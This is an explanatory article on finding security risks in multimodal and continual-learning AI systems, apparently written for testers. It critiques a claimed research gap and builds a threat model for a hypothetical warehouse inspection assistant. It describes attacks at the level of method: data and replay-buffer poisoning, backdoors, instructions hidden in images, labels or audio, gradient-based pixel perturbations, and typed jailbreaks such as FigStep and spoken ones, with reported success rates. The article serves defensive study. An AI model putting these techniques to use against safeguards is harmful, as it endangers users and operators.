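# Finding Security Risks in Multimodal and Continual-Learning AI Systems

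## Multimodal and continual-learning systems, and the claim that their security is under-studied

A multimodal model is an AI model that processes more than one kind of input or output (called a modality) together, such as text, images, audio or video. Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of tasks or batches of data, often after people have started using it, while trying to keep what it learned before. A system can have either property without the other, since a chat assistant can process photographs without learning from them, and a news recommender can retrain itself hourly using only clicks. Both kinds of system differ from the models that most AI security testing was developed for, which take one kind of input and have weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that stay fixed after release.

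In *AVISE*, a paper from the University of Oulu in Finland that introduces a testing tool, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) wrote that a "significant gap" remains for multimodal and continual-learning systems, both in theoretical security research and in automated methods of finding risks. This claim about a whole literature is harder to check than it looks, partly because it combines several claims and partly because people use "continual learning" for things that involve no learning.

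### How an image or a sound reaches a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that supplies a vector, a list of numbers. In a small open model the list might be 4,096 numbers long. All later steps operate on the sequence of vectors, and none of them checks whether a vector came from the table. So if another network can turn pictures into vectors of the right length, those vectors can be placed in the sequence among the ones for words.

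LLaVA-1.5, an open model released in 2023 by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, is a convenient example because its parts are simple. It resizes a picture to a square of 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches. An image encoder, a network already trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of fur also carries information about the dog around it. A much smaller network, the projector, converts each vector to the length that the language model expects. The resulting 576 vectors take up about as much room in the sequence as a page of text. Training on questions and answers about pictures adjusts the projector and the language model until the vectors help to predict the right answer.

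Models process sound the same way. Software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment, and an audio encoder converts the chart to vectors. The encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, produces 1,500 vectors from thirty seconds of audio, and several later models reuse this encoder. For video, most systems sample still frames and treat each as an image, sometimes with the soundtrack alongside.

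Some models instead keep the image vectors out of the main sequence and give the language model extra layers that attend to them. Others convert a picture into tokens from a fixed list, so that pictures and words share one vocabulary. In an older design, the cascade, a separate speech recogniser writes a transcript and the language model receives only that. A tester should find out early which design a system uses. In a cascade, a filter that catches a forbidden request when it is typed has a fair chance of catching it when it is spoken. With an encoder and a projector, there is no transcript to filter. The vectors need not correspond to any word, and a slight change to the pixels moves them slightly, in a direction that an attacker with a copy of the encoder can calculate. An attacker can't adjust text this gradually, because tokens are discrete.

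### Learning in sequence, and forgetting

In ordinary training, developers gather all their data, shuffle it, train the model and then leave its weights alone. Shuffling matters because training works by small corrections. An algorithm measures the model's error (the loss) on a handful of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. When pictures of cats and dogs are mixed together, the adjustments balance out. If all the cats come in January and all the dogs in February, nothing in February corrects the weights for cats, and since the same weights serve for both, training on dogs overwrites what the model learned about cats. This loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and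 quickly lost the sums it had learned first.

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things, and stability is its ability to retain what it has already learned. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while one that is simply trained further on new data is highly plastic but readily forgets. Continual-learning methods try to find a tolerable balance between the two. The security risk is that whatever helps a model retain earlier learning may also help it retain something an attacker inserted into the training data.

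Replay is the simplest method. The system stores old examples in a replay buffer and mixes some of them into every new round of training, so that they keep influencing the model alongside the new examples. Since the buffer can't hold the whole history, the system needs a rule for which examples to keep. A common one, reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. With 1,000 slots and 50,000 examples, that chance is 2%. Replay is robust and easy to understand, but it requires keeping old data, which privacy rules may forbid or the volume of data may make impractical. It also means that a bad example in the buffer affects the model repeatedly.

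Regularization keeps no old examples. It penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published in 2017. In place of the loss on the new task alone, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value when training on the old task finished. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance, meaning how much the model's predictions on the old task would change if the weight moved a little. The penalty holds a weight close to its old value if Fᵢ is large and lets it move almost freely if Fᵢ is near zero. λ scales the penalty for all weights, so it sets the trade-off between stability and plasticity. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary further training, and when λ is very high, the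 important weights barely move. The importance scores are approximations, and they become less reliable as tasks accumulate.

Learned prompts avoid the conflict by leaving the main model frozen. These prompts are short sequences of vectors, not sentences. Training adjusts them, and the system places them in front of the input to steer the frozen model towards a task. Learning to Prompt, a 2022 method from Zifeng Wang and colleagues, keeps a pool of such prompts, each with a vector called a key. The frozen model makes a summary vector of the incoming image, and the system picks the prompts whose keys are closest to it. Training changes only the prompts, the keys and a small classifier at the end, so it cannot erode old knowledge in the main network. The system therefore stores what it learns after release in a small set of numbers, together with the rule that selects among them. Those numbers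 are also weights, so changing them fits the definition of an update used for all three families, which is one round of further training that changes some of the weights of a continual-learning system.

### Which systems really learn after release

Multimodal models are clearly in use. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, processes text, images and sound in one network, and Google's Gemini models also accept all three. People routinely photograph a form or a broken appliance and ask a chat assistant about it. It is less clear that continual learning is in use. Even Lempinen and colleagues, who say multimodal models are already used in real applications, describe continual learning as "an essential method" for the next advances in AI.

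Continual learning is also in use, though mostly out of sight. In 2022 engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described Monolith, a recommendation system that trains on users' behaviour as it arrives and copies changed parameters to the live service at intervals of minutes. Language models have followed. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a code editor, reported that they were training the model behind its code suggestions on whether programmers accepted them, and that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next took one and a half to two hours. Both systems update their weights using strangers' behaviour, with very little time for anyone to inspect the data. Neither much resembles the standard laboratory set-up for continual learning, in which a classifier learns ten kinds of object, then ten more, and so on, so it is somewhat uncertain how far laboratory results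 apply to them.

Most chat assistants are instead retrained periodically. Their developers collect data over weeks or months, filter it, train a new version, test it and release it, and the weights do not change until the next release. Users' conversations may end up in the next training set, so an attacker can still try to influence what the model learns. But the attacker has to wait, and the developer has a chance to inspect both the data and the finished model. Many companies mean this periodic retraining when they say that a product keeps improving.

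Stored memory doesn't change a model's weights, although to a user it looks the most like learning. ChatGPT's memory feature, available since 2024, writes down facts about a user, and the software inserts them as text into later conversations. If a note is false or malicious, someone who finds it can delete it, which ends its direct effect on later conversations. Nobody can remove the effect of a bad training example this way, because what the model learned from it is spread across many weights along with everything else.

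### Names for the attacks

Some attacks happen while a model is learning. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph. Without the trigger, the model behaves well and passes its tests. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, uses the wider term model poisoning, which also covers tampering with the data pipeline, the model itself or its supply chain. The guide places all of these attacks in "the training phase (development phase)". That is reasonable for most models, but a continual-learning system never finishes training, so anyone who can supply it with data can still try to poison it after it leaves the developer.

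Other attacks require only a trained model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong. Lempinen and colleagues mention the standard example of a stop sign that a vision system mistook for a speed limit sign. They also mention patch attacks, in which a printed sticker on a physical object causes the same kind of error. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an image, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Lempinen and colleagues also use the term for a user openly typing a command to ignore earlier instructions, which is hard to distinguish from a jailbreak. Hidden instructions are the bigger problem for a multimodal model because attackers can also put them in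 the images and recordings it accepts.

Red teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team begins with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides what counts as success. Lempinen and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order as rules that call for such testing, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

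*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) examines 22 red-teaming studies of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. All 22 come with materials for reproducing the work. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. The studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, attacks through tools, and memory poisoning, which is planting false facts or instructions in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Poisoned weight updates are not on that list. Someone who searched for security work on AI that "learns from experience" would find these studies and might conclude that the security of continual learning is well studied, even though the experiments concern stored notes rather than weight updates.

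### Where the claim comes from

Lempinen and colleagues say three times that the security of multimodal and continual-learning systems is under-studied. In their introduction, they describe "insufficient research"; in the background section, a gap in theory and automated methods; and in the conclusion, a gap in research and tooling. They use the claim to explain why someone should build a tool like theirs, but their paper does not test it. Their experiment put text conversations to nine language models, and they list tests for multimodal and continual-learning systems as future work. They also do not count publications. The claim may still be correct, but its support has to come from other work, and they cite two sources.

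One is *Exploring research and tools in AI security* (Narula, Ghasemigol and colleagues, 2025), a systematic mapping study that sorted 123 selected studies of AI security to see which metrics, tools, standards and themes the field works on. Mapping studies are good at showing where papers cluster but less good at proving an absence, since a topic can have no papers in the map because nobody works on it, because the search terms missed it, or because the papers appeared afterwards. Relevant papers could have appeared afterwards here, because *IEEE Access* accepted the study on 27 April 2025, a year and a day before the date on the Oulu paper, and a year is a long time in this field. The abstract mentions "significant gaps in the current literature" but does not list multimodal or continual-learning systems among them.

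The other is *Advancing Trustworthy AI* (2025), in which Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene compared robustness toolboxes, which are software packages for attacking models and measuring how well they withstand the attacks. According to Lempinen and colleagues, the comparison found a broad range of methods for assessing generative systems that work with images, but very few for those that work with text, audio or video. They add that Narula and colleagues emphasize the same shortage and also call for tests closer to real conditions, since tools that perform well in a laboratory may perform worse with real users and unexpected interactions.

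This gives some support to the claim about multimodal systems, but less than it first appears to, because a shortage of tools for audio concerns only one modality. The faults specific to multimodal models arise from combining modalities, as when a harmless sentence and a harmless picture together make a request that the model should have refused. A toolbox could cover every modality separately and still miss all of these faults. The finding on text also seems at odds with the Oulu paper itself, which lists four prominent tools for assessing language models and says in its conclusion that scanners for text already exist. Perhaps Agarwal and Nene's remark holds for robustness toolboxes but not for AI security tools in general, in which case it may understate what exists for audio and video as well.

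The claim has much less support for continual-learning systems than for multimodal ones. Apart from stating the gap, Lempinen and colleagues use the two works to make points about modalities, realistic testing, and the strengths and weaknesses of existing tools, such as how hard it is to learn to write custom attacks for one of them. They report no count of continual-learning papers, no search for them, and no test of a toolbox on a model that was still being updated. The shortage of audio and video methods isn't evidence for this gap either, because a tool can handle every modality and still assume that the model's weights never change. The continual-learning half of the claim therefore rests on citations that, as the paper presents them, are about something else. It may still be true, but someone needs to check.

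Two reviews for the British government indicate the size of the literature. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* found 415 documents, including 323 academic papers. It reported that the academic work usually tests its methods in a laboratory "with unrealistic threat models"; Narula and colleagues make a similar complaint. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes a review that used data-driven techniques to find more than 9,100 sources from 2020 onwards. The 123 studies in the mapping would be a little over 1% of that. The methods differ too much for the percentage to mean much, but it shows how much a careful selection can leave out.

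The Lancaster team named five areas that need more research: the integrity of data, the infrastructure under AI systems, risks to and from end users, the provenance of data and models, and the safe disposal of old models. It also flagged AI agents as an emerging threat with significant research gaps. It did not name multimodal or continual-learning systems, but the five areas are broad and the first is closely related to continual learning, so the omission is weak evidence that the Oulu authors exaggerate. Under data integrity, the team called for ways to guarantee or formally verify that the data an AI system uses is sound. Such a guarantee matters far more for a system that trains on whatever data arrived in the last hour than for one trained once, whose developer can at least inspect the data beforehand.

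### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence from Oulu contains four claims, one for each pairing of two kinds of system with two kinds of missing work, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Theory for multimodal systems | General results on how much an attacker can achieve by changing an image, a sound, or several inputs at once |
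| Automation for multimodal systems | Software that generates attacks across modalities, runs them and judges the outcome without a person writing each test |
| Theory for continual-learning systems | Results that limit what poisoned data can do over a series of updates, where each starts from the weights the last one left |
| Automation for continual-learning systems | Software that repeats security tests as the weights change and can tell which update introduced a fault |

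Lempinen and colleagues do not define "theoretical," which can be read loosely or strictly. In the loose sense, it covers any academic study of how attacks work, including taxonomies and threat models, and by that standard almost every area of AI security has some theoretical work. The strict sense is limited to mathematics, above all certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. The strict sense is more useful because a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, while a test covers only those that somebody tried.

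One good paper or working tool does not refute the claim that the security of these systems is under-studied, but it does mean the claim can only be that existing work covers too little, not that there is none. Supporting that claim requires stating which modalities, continual-learning methods, attackers and model sizes the existing work covers.

A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Lempinen and colleagues advise running every test many times under the same conditions and combining the results. This is harder to automate for continual-learning systems, because if the system is still learning, the conditions may change before the last run is over.

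## Listing what an attacker can reach and change

A red team first writes down its threat model, which states what the test assumes, most importantly about the attacker. Nobody can repeat the test without knowing these assumptions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two examples. In one, an AI office assistant can read and send email, and an outsider hides instructions in a message to make it send back company data. In the other, a general chatbot gives an ordinary user false legal advice, which the user relies on in court. The same language model could power both systems, but a test for hidden instructions would not reveal the bad legal advice.

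A threat model also includes the attacker's goals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models by three goals: making the system misbehave, extracting private information and making the system unavailable. For a system that keeps learning, it is more practical to list wrong outputs, leaked data, lost abilities and hidden control through a backdoor. Lost abilities include both forgetting and failing to learn something new. NIST counts backdoors as misbehaviour, but they deserve their own entry because accuracy tests can miss them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one goal can serve another. For example, an attacker may first need to control what a model does to extract private data.

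### The warehouse assistant

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to inspect deliveries. A worker photographs a pallet, records a short voice note and types a comment, and the assistant recommends accepting the goods, repacking them or sending them back. The assistant also stores notes about suppliers, such as that one firm's cartons always arrive scuffed, and the software adds the relevant notes to later inspections. When a worker presses "confirm", the software adds the case to a pool. Every Sunday night, the company retrains the model on that week's pool, mixed with older cases from a replay buffer. The original model was an open multimodal model, which the company downloaded with its image and audio encoders and then adapted.

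A supplier might want to fool this system into accepting damaged goods, and a thief might want it to overlook missing boxes. The OWASP AI Exchange's free guide, *AI Security Overview*, recommends asking about motive early because many possible attacks would benefit nobody. In its example, a patient who photographs a skin complaint for diagnosis normally has no reason to fake the picture, but would have one if a restaurant owed compensation for the rash.

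### Inputs and the converter

OWASP advises testers of AI agents to list every external input before they start. An input belongs on the list if an outsider can affect its contents, even without an account. For example, suppliers can't log in to the warehouse assistant, but they print the labels that workers photograph. *ARGUS* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompt injection in multimodal models, assumes this kind of attacker. The attacker can plant instructions in images, video or audio that the application reads, but can't see the model's weights or the application's hidden instructions and knows only what a regular user could find out.

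NIST reports that attacks on one modality can compromise multimodal models across many tasks, even when the other modalities still carry the right information. Training on clean data from several modalities doesn't seem to fix this. A truthful voice note may therefore not correct a doctored photograph, so a tester can't leave photographs off the list just because the worker also sends a voice note.

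The converter, meaning the encoder and projector, is a separate point of entry. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), an image aimed only at the visual encoder can cause problems later, when the model combines it with text. The attacker needs only a copy of the encoder or something similar, so a company that uses a public encoder is exposed even if it keeps its adapted model secret. Someone who can replace the encoder file has much more power. Many developers don't change the encoder's weights when they retrain the rest of the model, so their weekly updates would not overwrite the tampering.

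### What the system learns from

More people can reach the data a system collects for its next update than can reach its weights. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) lists a malicious employee, an intruder in the database, an outside firm that does the training, and someone who plants altered objects where the system will later record them. All six of the paper's attacks require the attacker to know that the model learns continually, to have the data for one update, and to know at least one label from another update. Four of them also require access to the model and its learning method, though an attacker may be able to approximate the model by querying it and training an imitation.

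The harm may also appear later than the tampering. Kluss and Bunzel showed on small image collections that poisoned data in one update can hinder learning in a later update, even when the later data is clean. In the warehouse, tampered cases this week might keep the model from learning to recognize water damage when the company adds that category next week. A test on Monday morning would miss the problem because the model has not yet tried to learn the category. So the threat model should record when each kind of harm could appear as well as where the attacker gets in.

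*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a paper on software that watches networks for attacks, considers an attacker who can rewrite examples stored in the replay buffer but has no access to the model. Because training repeatedly reuses whatever the buffer holds, the attacker only needs to tamper with it once.

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) assumes an attacker with even less power, an insider who can choose which stored examples the system replays but can't alter any image, label or weight. The total amount of replay is fixed, so replaying some categories more often means replaying others less, and the model forgets the neglected ones. The insider needs the stored labels and a record of the model's errors, which the sampling software can often read already. Even with a limit on how far the mix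 of replayed categories could stray from normal, the attack cut the final accuracy of a basic replay method from about 50% to 29% on a ten-category image test. The attack doesn't apply to methods that keep no buffer of stored examples, such as most prompt-learning methods, so a tester has to know the learning method before listing the points of entry.

### Stored notes and parts from elsewhere

The OWASP AI Exchange groups an agent's stored memory with retrieved documents and standing instructions, as data that software inserts into the model's input. Anyone whose words can end up in a note may be able to plant a false one, without any access to training. In a system that also learns, a false note can affect the model's weights too. Suppose a note falsely says that a supplier's dented drums are harmless. The assistant recommends accepting them, and a hurried worker confirms. Once the case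 becomes training data on Sunday, deleting the note no longer undoes its effect.

Third-party models and datasets come last on the list because they are the hardest to inspect. NIST notes that large datasets are often lists of links to files on other people's servers, so no single organization controls what a developer downloads. A buyer can often audit open-source software by reading its code but may be unable to find a fault in a model's weights. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely so that it will run on a phone. NIST cites research in which the full version of a language model appeared harmless but the compressed version was harmful, so if the warehouse's phones run a compressed model, that is the version to test.

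The OWASP AI Exchange warns that model providers are typically not very open about their security measures, so asking the supplier may not help much. Published documentation is often no better. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from the public repository Hugging Face. Of these, 64,116 (14%) had a section related to risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections had no real content, and nearly 53,000 were still the unfilled template. That left 9,668 cards with real content about risks, about 2% of the total, and 2,672 once duplicates were removed. Privacy and security made up 3% of the risks in the final catalogue.

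The snapshot dates from July 2024, and the repository contains many minor models because anyone can upload to it. The most widely used models may therefore be better documented than these figures suggest. Still, a card that mentions no security risks is very weak evidence that there are none. A tester should enter "unknown" in the threat model and then either test the component or get evidence from the supplier.

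### The threat model filled in

| Point of entry | Who can reach it | What they must know | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Workers; suppliers, through labels and packaging | How the assistant reacts to words or patterns in a picture | Acceptance of damaged goods |
| Voice notes | Workers; delivery drivers and others within earshot | That the assistant acts on background speech | A wrong recommendation |
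| Typed comments | Workers; anyone with a stolen login | Only what a user can see | A wrong recommendation, or leaked supplier data |
| Image and audio encoders | Anyone who can get a crafted input recorded; administrators and the original developer, by changing the files | Which public encoder the company uses, or how to alter it | Wrong outputs; hidden control if they change the files |
| Confirmed cases | Workers; suppliers, indirectly; database administrators | When retraining happens and which categories are coming | Lost abilities or hidden control |
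| Replay buffer | Engineers; intruders on the training server | The stored labels and, ideally, the model's errors | Loss of the ability to spot chosen kinds of damage |
| Stored notes | Workers; suppliers, if the assistant makes notes from labels | What sort of statement the assistant saves | Favourable treatment that lasts, or leaked data |
| Downloaded model and datasets | Their developers; whoever hosts the files | Little or nothing about the warehouse | Hidden control over every system built on them |

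Suppliers have no login, but they can influence at least half of these rows. Their power over training is limited because a supplier affects what is in the photograph, while a worker decides whether to confirm the assistant's answer, and the confirmed answer becomes the label. NIST lists this restriction separately among attacker capabilities because an attacker who can't choose labels has to find poisoned examples that work with correct ones. A bribed worker doesn't face this restriction, and a careless worker who confirms every answer removes it for suppliers.

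### Why nobody can test every combination

In a single inspection, content reaches the warehouse model through four channels: the photo, the voice note, the typed comment and the stored notes. An attacker may tamper with one or more of them, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations to test, excluding the case where every channel is clean.

That count leaves out what the attacker does to each channel. With five types of attack per channel, each channel has six possible states and the total rises to 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295. Timing and order matter too, because a false note planted in the first week may work only alongside a photograph in the third. If each piece can arrive in any of four weeks, a channel has 21 possible states and the total is 21⁴ − 1 = 194,480. If the tester runs each case twenty times because a model's answers vary, and each run takes ten seconds, one machine would need about 450 days.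 The company would have retrained the model 64 times in that period.

Each "type of attack" also covers a vast number of inputs, so more machines would shorten the wait but still not make it possible to test them all. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels consists of 338,688 numbers. Each number can be raised by one step, lowered by one step or left alone, which gives up to 3^338,688 pictures. That count is more than 160,000 digits long, and most people could not tell any of the pictures from the original.

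The threat model reduces the number of cases to test by ruling out what the attacker can't do. A supplier who can't type comments has three channels instead of four, which leaves 7 combinations instead of 15. Testers of ordinary software often go further and test only single conditions and pairs, since many faults need no more than two conditions. For the four warehouse channels with five attack types each, and ignoring timing, this would reduce 1,295 cases to 20 single attacks and 150 pairs. Testing these is a sensible place to start, but it would miss any fault that needs three channels at once, and such faults may not be rare in multimodal models.

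### Choosing the attacker

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The table covers only position and goal, so the tester still has to decide how much the attacker knows and how long they keep trying. Either choice can make a result meaningless.

An attacker with the model's weights (a white-box attacker) can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. An attacker without them (a black-box attacker) can send many queries and learn from the answers, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for example when the encoder is public and the rest is secret. The failure of a strong white-box attack is good evidence of safety. A black-box attack may fail only because the tester had too little information.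 A successful black-box attack is alarming because an outsider could repeat it, but a white-box success doesn't show that someone without the weights, such as a supplier with a label printer, could do the same.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as what the attacker knows. Suppose an altered label fools the assistant 1% of the time. A tester who tries once would almost certainly see the system resist, but a supplier who sends a hundred such pallets has about a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. OWASP therefore asks for rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also warns that a model's resistance to a single message does not predict its resistance over a long conversation.

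For a system that keeps learning, the tester must also choose between an attacker who reaches one update and one who reaches many. Sharshar and colleagues describe two backdoor attacks from earlier work. One requires access to every task the model learns, while the other requires access to only one and stays dormant until a particular category appears in a later task. A tester who checks only the update that the attacker touched would miss the second attack. A test that gives the attacker weekly access for a year, however, can overstate the risk from a supplier who makes one delivery.

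The poisoning rate can mislead readers because papers define it differently. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System*, a rate of 1% means that the buffer holds 1% of each category's training examples and the attacker has mislabeled all of them. A reader who assumed the more common meaning, that 1% of the examples are bad, would think the system far more fragile than the test showed. NIST says that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because papers don't share assumptions and methods.

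A usable result for the warehouse would therefore need to be fairly detailed. The testers might report that a supplier without access to the model's weights altered the labels on ten pallets a week for four weeks and got damaged goods accepted in 3 of 40 attempts. They would also say that they checked the model again after each Sunday's update. If they never tested the voice notes, OWASP would have them report that gap as a finding too.

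## Testing image, audio and video inputs

Once a threat model lists the channels an attacker can reach, the simplest test is to send the same harmful request through each of them. A tester types the request, prints it in a picture and records someone reading it aloud. A model may refuse the typed request but answer the printed or spoken one, and researchers have proposed several causes. Developers may have taught the model to refuse using mostly typed examples. Pixels and sound waves can be changed by tiny amounts, which makes it easier to search for an input that the model won't refuse. The converter may also produce vectors unlike those in the model's safety training, so that what the model learned about refusing doesn't apply to them.

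### The same request, typed, pictured and spoken

In safety training, developers give a model harmful requests and reward it for declining. If all the requests are typed, the model learns to refuse in response to the internal pattern that typed requests produce. A picture with the same meaning might produce a different pattern, in which case harmful requests should succeed more often with images than without.

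Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared text-only prompts with prompts that included an image on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Experienced red teamers wrote 363 scenarios covering illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour, each with a text-only version and a version with text and an image. The researchers sent both versions to every model in English and in Mexican Spanish, producing 5,808 answers. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers for harm on a five-point scale, and any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 26.0% for text alone and 24.4% with images.

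That average could hide a real weakness in handling images, because in 211 of the 363 image versions the harmful request stayed in the text and the picture beside it was harmless. Only the other 152 put words or harmful content into the picture.

The scenarios came from an earlier English study of the same companies' previous models, so readers can compare generations. The table gives attack success rates in English.

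| Models (older, newer) | Older, with image | Older, text only | Newer, with image | Newer, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 7.0% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 8.4% | 30.1% | 18.6% | 17.7% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 61.2% | 63.6% | 45.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 45.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 30.5% |

Among the older models, only Qwen's did worse with images. In every family except Pixtral, the difference between the channels has since almost disappeared. Ford and colleagues stress that attacks became less successful overall in three of the four families. With images, however, the success rate rose for Claude and GPT, more than doubling for GPT. The increase may not mean that GPT-5 is more dangerous. OpenAI trained it to give partial, safe answers where older models refused outright, and an annotator could rate such an answer "mildly harmful".

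The Spanish results are harder to explain. Role-play and other verbal tricks worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful pictures with innocent captions worked better. Ford and colleagues suggest that safety training, which uses mostly English, teaches models to recognize verbal tricks in English but not in Spanish. That would make the tricks work better in Spanish, but they found the opposite. They acknowledge that translation may have made the tricks less persuasive, though this wouldn't explain why the pictures worked better. Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable model in Spanish and Pixtral Large in English, so an English test may not rank models correctly for Spanish speakers.

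Undisguised spoken requests gave similar results. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested typed and spoken versions of 100 harmful requests on five models that accept audio directly: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and an audio version of GPT-4o. A scoring method called StrongREJECT rated each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied. Answers averaged 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. Yet 26% of the answers to spoken requests contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 10% for typed ones. Speech evidently made the models less likely to use these phrases without making their answers much more harmful, so a judge that only checked for the phrases would have reported a large difference.

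Refusal therefore seems to carry over from text to images and speech better than the first explanation predicts, at least for undisguised requests.

### Small changes to pixels and sound

An attacker with a copy of the model can search for a change to a picture that people won't notice but that alters the answer. If x is the picture, δ the change and y the answer the attacker wants, the search is for

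the δ that minimizes L(F(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

F is the model, and the loss L is small when the model is likely to give the answer y. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss. A program moves every value slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. One gradient calculation covers hundreds of thousands of pixel values. With text, the gradient only indicates which token swaps might help, and the program has to test them.

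The same search can serve several goals. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists altered pictures that make a model produce forbidden text, reveal earlier conversation, or waste the operator's money by writing far longer than it should.

Continuous inputs, such as images, make it easier to search for attacks, but attackers can also succeed with text alone. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the automatic text attacks of the time could not reliably break models trained to refuse harmful requests, while altered images easily broke multimodal ones. In the same year Andy Zou and colleagues published a text attack that uses gradients to guide the choice of tokens. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* that this method broke models trained to refuse and carried over to commercial systems.

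Image jailbreaks also transfer poorly between models, which limits most real attackers. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024, after trying more than 40 models, that images optimized to jailbreak one open model, or several at once, almost never worked on another. Images that only make a model misdescribe their contents transfer more easily, especially between models that share an encoder. A supplier whose only access to the warehouse assistant is through printed labels is therefore more likely to make it describe a crushed carton as intact than to jailbreak it with invisible noise.

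Attackers can target audio inputs by altering the waveform. Kapoor and colleagues describe work by Carlini and David Wagner in which a speech recogniser transcribed altered recordings as any phrase the attackers chose. Yao Qin and colleagues later hid the changes beneath louder sounds so that people couldn't hear them. These attacks started with digital files, and Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them in a room. A test that feeds files straight into the model is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker standing beside a microphone could do. Some video attacks change only a few frames, which takes less work than altering the whole clip.

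### Words in pictures and jailbreaks read aloud

Multimodal models learn to read signs, forms and screenshots, so an attacker can write a forbidden request in an image without computing gradients. FigStep, an attack by Yichen Gong and colleagues, puts a rephrased request into an image as text and adds a harmless typed instruction. It succeeded 82.5% of the time on average against six open models, most of them from 2023. A reasonable explanation is that these models' safety training used text, so they learned to read images without learning to refuse requests written in them. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness has shrunk in commercial models, although only 89 of their 363 image versions used words in pictures.

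Chen and colleagues tested the spoken equivalent by using three existing methods to write text jailbreaks and having a speech generator read them aloud. They also tested four attacks designed for sound. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores over the five models.

| Attack | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which writes and refines its own strategies | 0.87 | 0.61 |
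| ReNeLLM, which wraps the request in another task | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Best attacks designed for sound | – | 0.62 |
| Changes to speed, emotion or background noise | – | 0.23 |

Text jailbreaks were less effective when spoken, but they still roughly matched the best audio attacks and sometimes outperformed them. They also worked when the attacker could not type. The researchers chose persuasive prompts that had succeeded on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models, where they averaged 0.71. An attacker can therefore prepare a spoken jailbreak on a free model and use it against a voice assistant, which is much more practical than the pixel attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues could not transfer.

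These experiments also bear on the idea that a converter's vectors escape safety training by falling outside the familiar range. Chen and colleagues propose nearly the reverse: speech inherits the jailbreaks of text because the model represents the two so similarly. They prove a simple bound. Let δ now be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's internal representations of spoken and typed jailbreaks. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Then

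|P_audio(unsafe) − P_text(unsafe)| ≤ √(δ/2)

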